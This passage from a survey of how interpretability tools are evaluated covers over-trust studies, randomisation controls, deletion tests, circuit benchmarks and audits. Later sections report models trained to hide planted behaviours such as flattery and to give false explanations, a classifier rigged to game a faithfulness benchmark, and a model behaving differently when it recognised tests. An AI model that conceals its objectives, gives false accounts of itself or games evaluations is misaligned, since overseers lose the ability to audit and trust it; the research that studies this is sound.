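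Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how people use a tool once they have it. They gave 11 data scientists an interpretability tool and a model that predicted high incomes, with six kinds of problem planted for them to find. In one, they replaced the age of some high earners with 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. The charts showed the jump, but only four participants questioned it. Another participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available, and one reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right".

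In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This did not significantly change how reasonable participants found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. It did lower their confidence that the model was reasonable, so they were not ignoring the content altogether. Only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants, depending on the chart, could say exactly what the main axis measured. Participants found the charts convincing without understanding them, so a tool can benefit from its appearance even when it isn't very legible. Those with more experience of machine learning were somewhat less confident in the explanations. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which people misused or over-trusted interpretability tools.

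### Cost, missing answers and honest mistakes

Convenience explains much of why some tools became popular. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, a review of research up to 2026, attributes Grad-CAM's popularity to its simplicity and its compatibility with any convolutional network, the standard type for images. LIME and SHAP spread more slowly because they need careful sampling or approximation. Attention weights and chain-of-thought take even less work to obtain, since the model produces them anyway.

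Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both need only one backward pass, so compute can't explain why anyone preferred guided backpropagation. Sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers need training before use, so saving compute would be a reason to avoid them.

Researchers judged heatmaps by eye because they had no ground truth, but that only partly explains why they kept doing so. Comparing a network's heatmaps before and after replacing its weights with random numbers requires no ground truth and little effort, yet researchers didn't publish that comparison until guided backpropagation was four years old. Mahendran and Vedaldi, whom Adebayo and colleagues cite, had already given some warning by showing that some tools of this kind barely distinguish one neuron from another.

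Testing tools against known answers does not prevent the problem either. The first tool for explaining graph neural networks, which take networks of connected items as input, came with artificial graphs in which planted patterns determined the right answer. Researchers could score tools by whether they found the patterns. According to Chaszczewicz, the field still ran into the same obstacles as heatmaps and attention, where the results of later tests conflicted and left users unsure which tool to trust. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that deep learning also advanced through methods without much theory behind them. But prediction accuracy showed which of those methods worked, and explainability has no equally clear signal.

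An article in ACM Queue offers an explanation that has little to do with appearance. Researchers design a tool for a narrow technical purpose, and then they or others use it for something broader. For instance, people read the plain gradient, which holds only very close to one image, as a measure of how much each pixel mattered. The same account fits guided backpropagation, which was designed to show what a layer had learned, attention, which was designed to improve translation, and chain-of-thought, which was designed to get better answers. But it doesn't explain why people turned these particular by-products into explanations, when a network also produces many numbers that nobody tries to read. One likely reason is that these outputs already looked like explanations.

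All of this could have happened through honest error. Springenberg and colleagues said openly that guided backpropagation does not compute the true gradient, and other researchers found its faults and published them. It is harder to explain why some errors last longer than others. People would have suspected a faulty tool at once if it had turned every photograph into noise, but a tool that drew the outline of the bird gave them no reason to look for a fault.

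### Whether use fell after a tool failed

If researchers mainly wanted faithful tools, use of a tool should have fallen after its failures became known. There are some signs of this for guided backpropagation. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* cites an earlier survey of medical imaging that listed it among the leading techniques, behind Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. In the newer *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, the three most common methods were Grad-CAM (36 of 76 uses), attention maps (9) and SHAP (6). The two reviews cover different fields, so they don't establish a trend. The criticism had at least reached teaching material by 2023, when *Trustworthy Machine Learning* called guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors".

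Some researchers kept using guided backpropagation but tested it first. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a variant of it to networks that find objects in pictures, and reported that the maps for one of these networks passed the randomisation tests. Testing first is reasonable because whether the method fails depends on the network and the task.

Attention maps still came second in the dental review, years after the critical papers of 2019. Chain-of-thought also kept its reputation in part of the field. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* classified 1,000 papers on the subject from April 2024 to June 2025, all later than the first tests with planted cues, and found that 21.7% relied on chain-of-thought to make systems more interpretable or safer. The rest made weaker claims of this kind or none, as one would expect if most people use it to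 get better answers.

Sparse autoencoders are evidence against the idea that researchers choose tools by how readable the output looks. Google DeepMind deprioritized its research on them after a simple probe outperformed them, even though their features were as easy to label as before.

### Readable tools that passed

Grad-CAM is the main counterexample among heatmaps. Its maps are easy to read, it passed both of the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, and it is now the most common choice in several areas of medical imaging. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 of 32 studies used it or a closely related method. If researchers had chosen heatmaps for their sharpness, the more detailed Guided Grad-CAM should have replaced it.

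But Grad-CAM's success doesn't show that researchers chose it for its faithfulness. The review of brain tumour research attributes that success to the method's simplicity, and *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* says that a main motive for using such heatmaps is to promote confidence by aligning the highlighted regions with radiologists' reasoning. Choosing a tool for that reason is choosing it for plausibility, even though Grad-CAM also happens to pass the tests.

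The study by Kaur and colleagues shows that readable explanations need not be less faithful. One of its two tools was a generalised additive model, which computes its score as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … , with a separate curve for each input. Plotting the curves shows exactly how the model uses each input, so no second tool is needed to estimate this. In the income task, the model was about as accurate as the more complex one that other participants examined with SHAP (0.907 against 0.904), and participants read its charts more accurately. However, the two groups saw different models as well as different charts, and this approach suits tables with a few meaningful columns much better than photographs or text.

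### The six cases judged separately

Guided backpropagation shows the trade-off between legibility and faithfulness most clearly. The step that cleans up the map also discards information about the class, which makes the method a good candidate for a negative r in the selection model. Its inventors relied mainly on the pictures as evidence, and computing time doesn't explain its advantage over the plain gradient. Some doubt remains because it also beat the plain gradient on Binder and colleagues' blurring test.

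How readable attention maps were was mostly unrelated to how faithful they were. The weights are equally easy to plot whether or not they track importance, and Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for vector length improved both plausibility and faithfulness in translation. Attention maps are easy to produce, which is enough to explain why they spread, although it probably helped that they matched people's intuitions.

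Labelling a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly gives a crisper but less complete label. Researchers soon began to score labels by how well they predicted the neuron's activations, so appearance probably had less influence on which labelling methods stayed in use. How much less is uncertain, because some labels that are too broad also score well.

For sparse autoencoders, label scores were a poor guide to whether a feature came from anything the network had learned. In most designs, choosing a dictionary size also meant trading better labels against fewer gaps. But researchers chose between designs mainly on grounds other than label quality. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so the evidence doesn't settle how faithful a typical sparse autoencoder is.

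The developers of activation verbalizers openly selected for readability. Zhang and Turner's false-start experiment suggests that fluency was unrelated to truth. However, they varied the content of the starting texts but not the strength of the penalty that keeps the language normal, so their results can't show whether that penalty reduces accuracy.

Legibility and faithfulness in chain-of-thought can go together when a model needs written steps to solve a problem, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek's language reward created a trade-off between them. Google's accidental penalty did produce a clear trade-off, but that result is evidence about training objectives, not about how the field chose its tools.

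## Controls that a faithful tool should pass

Researchers rarely know the right explanation of a network, but they can often set up a case where a tool should find nothing and check whether it finds something anyway. In one such case, in 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain where activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. If a scan divides a brain into 10,000 small volumes, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 500 of them even when there is no real effect.

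*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. Its example is a BERT model with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing, some components of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes such weak correlations, but not effects that are far above chance yet no larger than the same tool would find in a random network.

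The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. A researcher states what the explanation should predict, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors, and the tool then makes an estimate from limited data. Such an estimate can go wrong in four ways:

- Another sample of texts or another random seed would have produced a different explanation.
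- Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits the network poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The tool measures something other than what the claim is about, as when a probe finds information in an activation and a researcher concludes that the network uses it.

### Random versions of the same network

The randomisation tests for heatmaps and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compared a trained network with one or a few random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. The researcher runs the tool on the trained network and on B random versions of it, and counts the number k of random versions that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

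p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random versions matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 versions it is 0.0099.

The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random versions each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews scored well above chance at every layer of a trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers.

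A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random versions kept the trained token embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore added spatial information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

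A tool that fails this test gives a score that doesn't depend on training, so the score is no evidence that the network learned anything. The explanation may still be true, since Heap and colleagues note that a random network can preserve structure already in its input.

Passing a control shows only that the explanation depends on what the control randomised. Randomising every weight tests whether the explanation depends on training at all. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether it depends on what the later layers add to them, and randomising a single block of layers tests whether it depends on that block. None of these controls shows that the explanation is correct for the trained network, but they take little compute, and some need only one run of the network for each input.

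### Partly random tools

A researcher can also leave the network unchanged and randomise part of the tool. Korznikov and colleagues did this by freezing or nearly freezing parts of an SAE at random values. If the randomised tool scores as well as the fully trained one, the score isn't evidence that training found the right values for those parts.

Raw scores make this comparison hard to judge, because a gap of 0.03 means more when the control scores 0.95 than when it scores 0.50. A normalised score corrects for this:

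N = (tool − control) / (1 − control).

N is how much of the possible improvement over the control the tool achieves, as a fraction. It is 1 for a perfect tool, 0 for a tool that only matches its control, and negative for one that does worse. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two judges, has the same form, with chance agreement as the control.

The table applies the formula to the headline SAE results, first with a floor of 0.50 as the control and then with the partly random SAE from the headline comparison. Guessing would score 0.50 on labels and probing, and an edit that does nothing would score roughly 0.50 on causal editing.

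| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE | N against the floor | N against the partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

The headline scores don't show how little each result depended on training the whole SAE. The trained SAE's label score of 0.90 represents 80% of the possible improvement over guessing, but a partly random SAE achieved most of that improvement too. Of the improvement still possible beyond the partly random SAE, full training achieved only 23% on labels, 10% on probing and none on editing.

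The normalised scores are sensitive to noise because the formula divides by a small number, and the label scores come from a single run. N would be 0.15 if the trained SAE's label score were 0.89, and 0.31 if it were 0.91. The −0.04 reflects a difference of only 0.01, so it doesn't show that randomness helped. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible.

The choice of control matters even more. The table follows the headline in using different partly random SAEs for different measures. If the control is always the SAE with nearly frozen directions, N is 0.17 for labels, 0.18 for probing and −0.04 for editing. If the control is the SAE with completely frozen directions, N for editing rises to 0.38. A normalised score therefore means little unless the researcher names the control and explains the choice.

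An SAE that clearly beats all these controls has gained something from training, but it may still have learned the wrong features, as most designs did on artificial data.

### Leaving the network out

An input-only baseline receives the same input and question as the tool, but nothing from inside the network. Li and colleagues used one to test activation verbalizers, and it did at least as well as the verbalizers. An edge detector is the equivalent baseline for heatmaps.

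If the baseline matches the tool, the test can't show that the tool reads anything from the network beyond the network's input. The tool may still be doing so, because a correct reading of an activation that encodes the input would give the same answers as reading the input directly. Researchers then need questions that can't be answered from the input alone.

If the tool beats a language model that reads only the text, its extra information may still not come from the network under study. The verbalizers that answered questions about invented people, for example, had learned the answers in their own training. The margin also depends on which language model is the baseline. A small one is easier to beat because it reads the text less well than a large one.

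### Predicting what an intervention will do

A more demanding test requires the explanation to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, state this as a condition called agreement. Let Δ be the actual change in an output score after an intervention, and let Δ̂ be the change implied by the explanation alone. The explanation passes if

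|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the largest error the researcher will accept. Suppose an explanation credits snow with 1.2 points of a network's wolf score. Removing the snow should lower the score by 1.2. If it falls by only 0.3 and ξ is 0.2, the explanation fails.

This failure may mean that the explanation is wrong about the snow, or that the removal produced an image so strange that the network's response tells us little about how it handles ordinary photographs. Madsen and colleagues therefore add a second condition, validity, which requires that the network was trained on the kind of altered input or internal state that the test uses. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked words, so masked inputs match its training. It also computes part of each output score as a sum of contributions from named concepts, so the effect of removing one contribution is known exactly.

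A correct prediction is better evidence for the numbers in an explanation than for the words. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation can perfectly predict the effect of changing this variable even though the label is incomplete.

Intervention tests can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. One such test starts with a proposed algorithm and a map that matches each variable in the algorithm to part of an activation. The researcher replaces one of these parts with its value from a run on a different input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to an algorithm for a simple language task, in which the model should continue a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop.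 John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With a complicated enough map, the algorithm's predictions were right 100% of the time for language models with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In effect, the map supplies the structure that the network lacks. Restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is some evidence that they don't always. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. These results suggest that researchers should report how complicated a map is and also test it on random networks.

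### When several explanations fit equally well

A control can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with the trained network, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations that all fit that network, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a tiny system. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X.

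Suppose a researcher looks for the nodes responsible for the output by setting all the others to zero. The output still equals X whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both, so all three explanations get a perfect score. Choosing the simplest explanation eliminates the one with both nodes, which is the only complete account, and leaves A and B tied. Testing more inputs wouldn't help, because X has only two values and the explanations agree on both.

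A new kind of intervention does help. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the real system outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that contains only A, while the explanation that contains both nodes passes both tests.

Large networks also have redundant paths, which is why switching off an important component can change little. In the small system, it was obvious which intervention would distinguish the explanations. In a large network, a backup path may be active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance where to look. The paper recommends that they report every explanation consistent with their test results. For the small system, before the extra interventions, that would have meant reporting that either path is sufficient.

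### Deleting what a heatmap marks

Deletion tests are the usual way to measure the faithfulness of heatmaps. The researcher removes the pixels that a map marks as most important, for example by replacing them with a uniform colour, and measures how much the network's performance falls. A larger fall counts as evidence that the map is faithful. The test is easy to run, but the altered images are unlike the training images, and the network may fail because they are unfamiliar.

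Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. More than four-fifths of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with damaged images rather than from the loss of useful information.

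Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the marked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. The better a tool is at finding informative pixels, the less accurate the new network should be. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. Without retraining, a ranking that put those four last still made a simple linear model fail quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held up until the informative inputs began to disappear.

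On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad averages many maps, and Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer averaged maps because they look less noisy. But SmoothGrad also failed to beat random pixels, and for the plain gradient and integrated gradients it was worse than a single map. A variant that squares the maps before averaging them did far better than random.

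Retraining takes a lot of computation. The study produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight tools at five levels of deletion with three repetitions, which took 120 training runs. ImageNet would have required too much computation, so the paper used a dataset of much smaller images.

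ROAR also tests a retrained network rather than the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network relies on snow to the left of a wolf, and there is just as much snow to the right. A faithful map marks the left patch, but once that patch is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the right one, and the map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues remove several different fractions of the pixels because a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal such redundancy. A good score shows that the marked pixels carried information about the label, which the original network probably, but not certainly, used.

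### Faithfulness measures that disagree

Different measures can favour different tools because they test different claims. Infidelity, a common measure, tests the amounts an explanation assigns to features by averaging the squared difference between the claimed and actual effects of a change. Deletion tests check the order of the features, for example by removing the top one and measuring how far the score falls. Suppose snow adds 3 points to a wolf score and ears add 2. One explanation assigns 2.4 points to snow and 2.6 to ears, while another assigns 30 and 20. If each change removes one of the two features, infidelity is 0.36 for the first explanation and 526.5 for the second, so it favours the first. The deletion test favours the second, because removing its top feature, snow, lowers the score by 3, while removing the first explanation's top feature, ears, lowers it by 2.

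Recent comparisons have found such disagreement. In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluated explanation tools on models that read documents, one faithfulness measure had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, while infidelity and another measure had none. Those two also failed to separate the tools reliably, so noise may partly explain the lack of correlation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no measures to written explanations of answers to common-sense questions. The measures disagreed on an average of 48% of the explanations across four language models, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

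Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers can justify a measure by what the explanation claims and what it is for. They consider the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone a loan, which list the principal reasons. The notices don't state how much each reason counted, so infidelity would test a claim that the notices don't make. The purpose of the notices doesn't settle every choice, because a lender still has to decide, for example, which other applicants or altered applications to compare the refused one with.

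### Choosing tools by their test scores

If people choose tools by test results instead of appearance, toolmakers will start to optimise for the tests. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score that is valid for existing tools can stop being valid once people develop new ones to raise it, because the new tools may break the link between the score and quality.

ROAR results can improve even when a heatmap gains no information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps with simple filters that had no access to the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with another. It was at least as effective on ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such side effects.

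The shape of the deleted area probably explains this. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% after a single random rectangle of the same area was deleted. A network can infer the colour of a missing pixel from its neighbours, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird. This may also partly explain the success of the squared maps, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these maps tended to remove whole objects.

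A developer who controls the model can cheat more directly. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) modified a text classifier to detect when a tester had deleted the highlighted words and then report almost no confidence in its original answer. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy or the highlights on ordinary reviews. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real tool had scored without this change. The method only works for someone who can alter the model, but many developers supply both the model and its explanations.

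The controls have loopholes too. A developer can undertrain a partly random SAE, choose a weak language model as the input-only baseline, or test only interventions whose results are easy to predict. A tool that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass the random-weight control, because its maps would change completely whenever the weights did.

Combining tests makes it harder for an unfaithful tool to pass, but some combinations still miss the same failure. For example, a tool could use the weights as a seed to place a random rectangle on each photograph. It would pass the random-weight control and easily beat random pixels on ROAR, although its maps would contain no useful information about how the network classifies images. Testing a predicted intervention would expose it. If the rectangle marked what mattered, changes outside it should barely affect the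 score, but a tester who chose those changes after seeing the map would soon find one that affected the score substantially.

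## Tests with known answers, practical tasks and better research habits

A control can show that a tool reports something when there is nothing to find, but not that it finds the right thing when something is there. To test that, researchers need a network whose workings they already know, such as one they have built.

### Networks built to run a known algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) presents a program that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers can then test their tools on a network they fully understand. According to the paper, however, nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model this way.

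Compiled networks are also very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. They therefore trained 86 small networks to run known algorithms. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs. The other runs a simplified version of an algorithm that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John.

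Gupta and colleagues' training assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and one part is assigned the whole calculation. Training replaces that part's activation with its value for another input, x′, and penalises the network unless the output becomes 3x′ + 2. But if one unassigned part added x and another subtracted it, the two would cancel out and the network would avoid the penalty, even though it doesn't work as planned. Training therefore also swaps the activations of unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. Swapping the part that adds x would change the output by x′ − x, so the network has to stop using that part.

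ACDC and subnetwork probing are two tools for finding circuits, the sets of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe perform particular tasks. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that make little difference, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. The two had done about equally well when researchers compared their results with circuits that people had worked out by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 networks with known circuits (p ≈ 0.0004). A gradient-based tool called edge attribution patching did about as well as ACDC when combined with integrated gradients, but poorly without them.

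Gupta and colleagues' training method may explain part of this. They trained each network until it passed every swap test, which seems to have left it with very small gradients, and these handicap some gradient-based tools. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that any tool that fails on these simple networks will not be faithful on large ones. That doesn't follow if the tool failed because of the small gradients, which an ordinary network may not have.

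Known circuits can also test written explanations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 known circuits with 163 descriptions of what individual components do, and had language-model agents explain the components. They found the agents promising, but say that reliably validating the explanations remains the main obstacle.

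The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses ordinary language models. Half of it compares tools that find circuits. The researchers keep a circuit, replace everything outside it with activations from a different input, and measure how much of the network's behaviour on the task remains. They repeat this at ten circuit sizes, and the score is the average gap from the full network's behaviour, so 0 is best. On the ordinary models, random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75, and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.00 to 0.22. On the Mary-and-John task, a tool that compares vectors without intervening on anything did worse than random circuits on two of the four models tested.

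The other half tests whether a tool can find where a network stores one step of a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researchers take the part of the activation the tool identified and replace it with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the tool is right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method overall was trained using the proposed algorithm, while SAE features did no better than neurons. Every method did poorly on the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the tools missed it or these models have no such variable, a doubt that testing on a network with a planted algorithm would remove.

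Later entries improved substantially on this half of the benchmark by using non-linear maps, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can fit an algorithm even to a network with random weights, so these gains would be more convincing alongside results from such networks.

### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

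Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. One tool, which swaps the activation of each connection and measures the effect, had found the best circuits of any method on GPT-2, with a score of 0.02 (lower is better). On the network with the known circuit, it was worse than random at picking out the true connections (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Because the tool is slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may have hurt its results.

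The two scores also measure different things. The GPT-2 score measures whether a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, and the planted-circuit score measures whether the tool found the right connections. The planted circuit may be unlike a natural one, but the circuits found in GPT-2 may also reproduce the behaviour with some wrong connections. Nobody can check those connections, because GPT-2's true circuit is unknown.

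Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the usual way of scoring circuits makes more mistakes on ordinary language models than on models with planted circuits (from InterpBench). They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same tool. For each pair, they checked which circuit ranked higher by score on one set of prompts, and which more often gave the right answers on another set (in most tasks, the full network's own answers). When they replaced the signals outside a circuit with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit ranked higher in 18.0% of pairs from ordinary models and 8.7% from InterpBench. When they used zeros instead, the figures were 41.2% and 28.9%.

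The two groups of models also had different tasks, so planting the circuits may not explain the difference. Most of the mistakes were small. In misjudged pairs from the ordinary models, the circuit chosen by the score was on average only one or two percentage points worse when tested with activations from other prompts. But someone who tried the score only on planted circuits would underestimate how often it is wrong.

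Geng and colleagues think the mistakes arise because replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. For 100 pairs that the score had persistently misjudged, they tried restoring different selections of the outside signals, from about 5% to 80% of the groups they could restore. They found a selection that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts for 96 pairs, and one of the smallest size was enough for 60. But the search tried up to 50 selections per pair, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside a count of how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

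### Audits of models with a hidden flaw

In auditing tests, researchers plant a flaw in a model instead of an algorithm. The teams that audited the model by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues didn't know its hidden objective. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit to it. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

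With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools did not look inside the model. One had a second language model write many openings for the target model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional next word from its middle layers, helped little. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions that the agent wasted time investigating.

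Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. They trained half the models on documents describing it and half on conversations demonstrating it. Continuing texts worked up to 86.6% of the time on the models trained on documents, probably because it resembles how they learned the behaviour. On the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The best scores probably overstate how well these tools would do on a real flaw, because there may be no training documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a network.

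An auditing tool may also appear to work when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model's hidden rule was a decision tree using between one and four of the facts. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third to give none. A language-model agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. The table shows the percentage of predictions the agent got right, with margins of error of about two points.

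| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when its answers were true. When they were not, the most useful tool was relevance patching, which refines the gradient to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision. Its scores depended mainly on whether a fact was part of the rule. The logit lens did not help, and its scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the rule used it.

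Zhong and colleagues also proved that any tool can raise the agent's best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the agent already knows from the new case, the ten decisions and the model's explanation. If I is 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, the tool can't help.

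When the model gave no explanation or a false one, even relevance patching improved the score by only four or five points over using the ten decisions alone. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with those decisions, without looking inside the model, scored 77.1% and 78.5% on the same two groups. The program searched only for trees because the rule was known to be one, an advantage that an auditor of a real model would not have.

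### Beating the best simple method

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should judge their work by its results on practical tasks. They should start with a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and choose a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. They should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a linear probe, and develop something more complicated only if these fail.

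The team cites its own work on SAEs as a warning. It spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but could not say what lower error meant for anything else. It learned more from testing specific predictions, such as that a classifier built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. That prediction turned out to be largely false.

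Its main example of success comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025) also uses this case to argue for practical tasks in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change of direction.

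A tool can be useful without being faithful, however. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. The highlights improve users' decisions without describing the model's reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay posted on an Effective Altruism forum, argues that once researchers have to beat simple baselines, the work that survives will be whatever beat them, whether or not it produced any understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories.

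The Sonnet example shows that usefulness sometimes depends on the explanation being true. The 8% is a better estimate of how the model behaves in real use if subtracting the vector removed its suspicion of a test, but a side effect of the experiment if the subtraction simply made the model behave worse. The steering looks equally successful in both cases, and Nanda's team acknowledges that ruling out side effects is a core difficulty.

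Nanda's team replies to critics who care about understanding by arguing that a practical task can test it. For example, if one direction in activation space controls a model's refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and anyone can check whether it does. This kind of test selects for faithfulness more strongly than a test of general usefulness, because a false explanation would probably predict the wrong result. The team also warns against optimising too hard for any one task. A lie detector that reacts only to phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without writing them.

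### Asking people to predict the model

User studies often ask people whether an explanation was clear or helpful. A stricter kind asks them to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such experiments with 1,150 people recruited online. One experiment used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues trained. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new ones.

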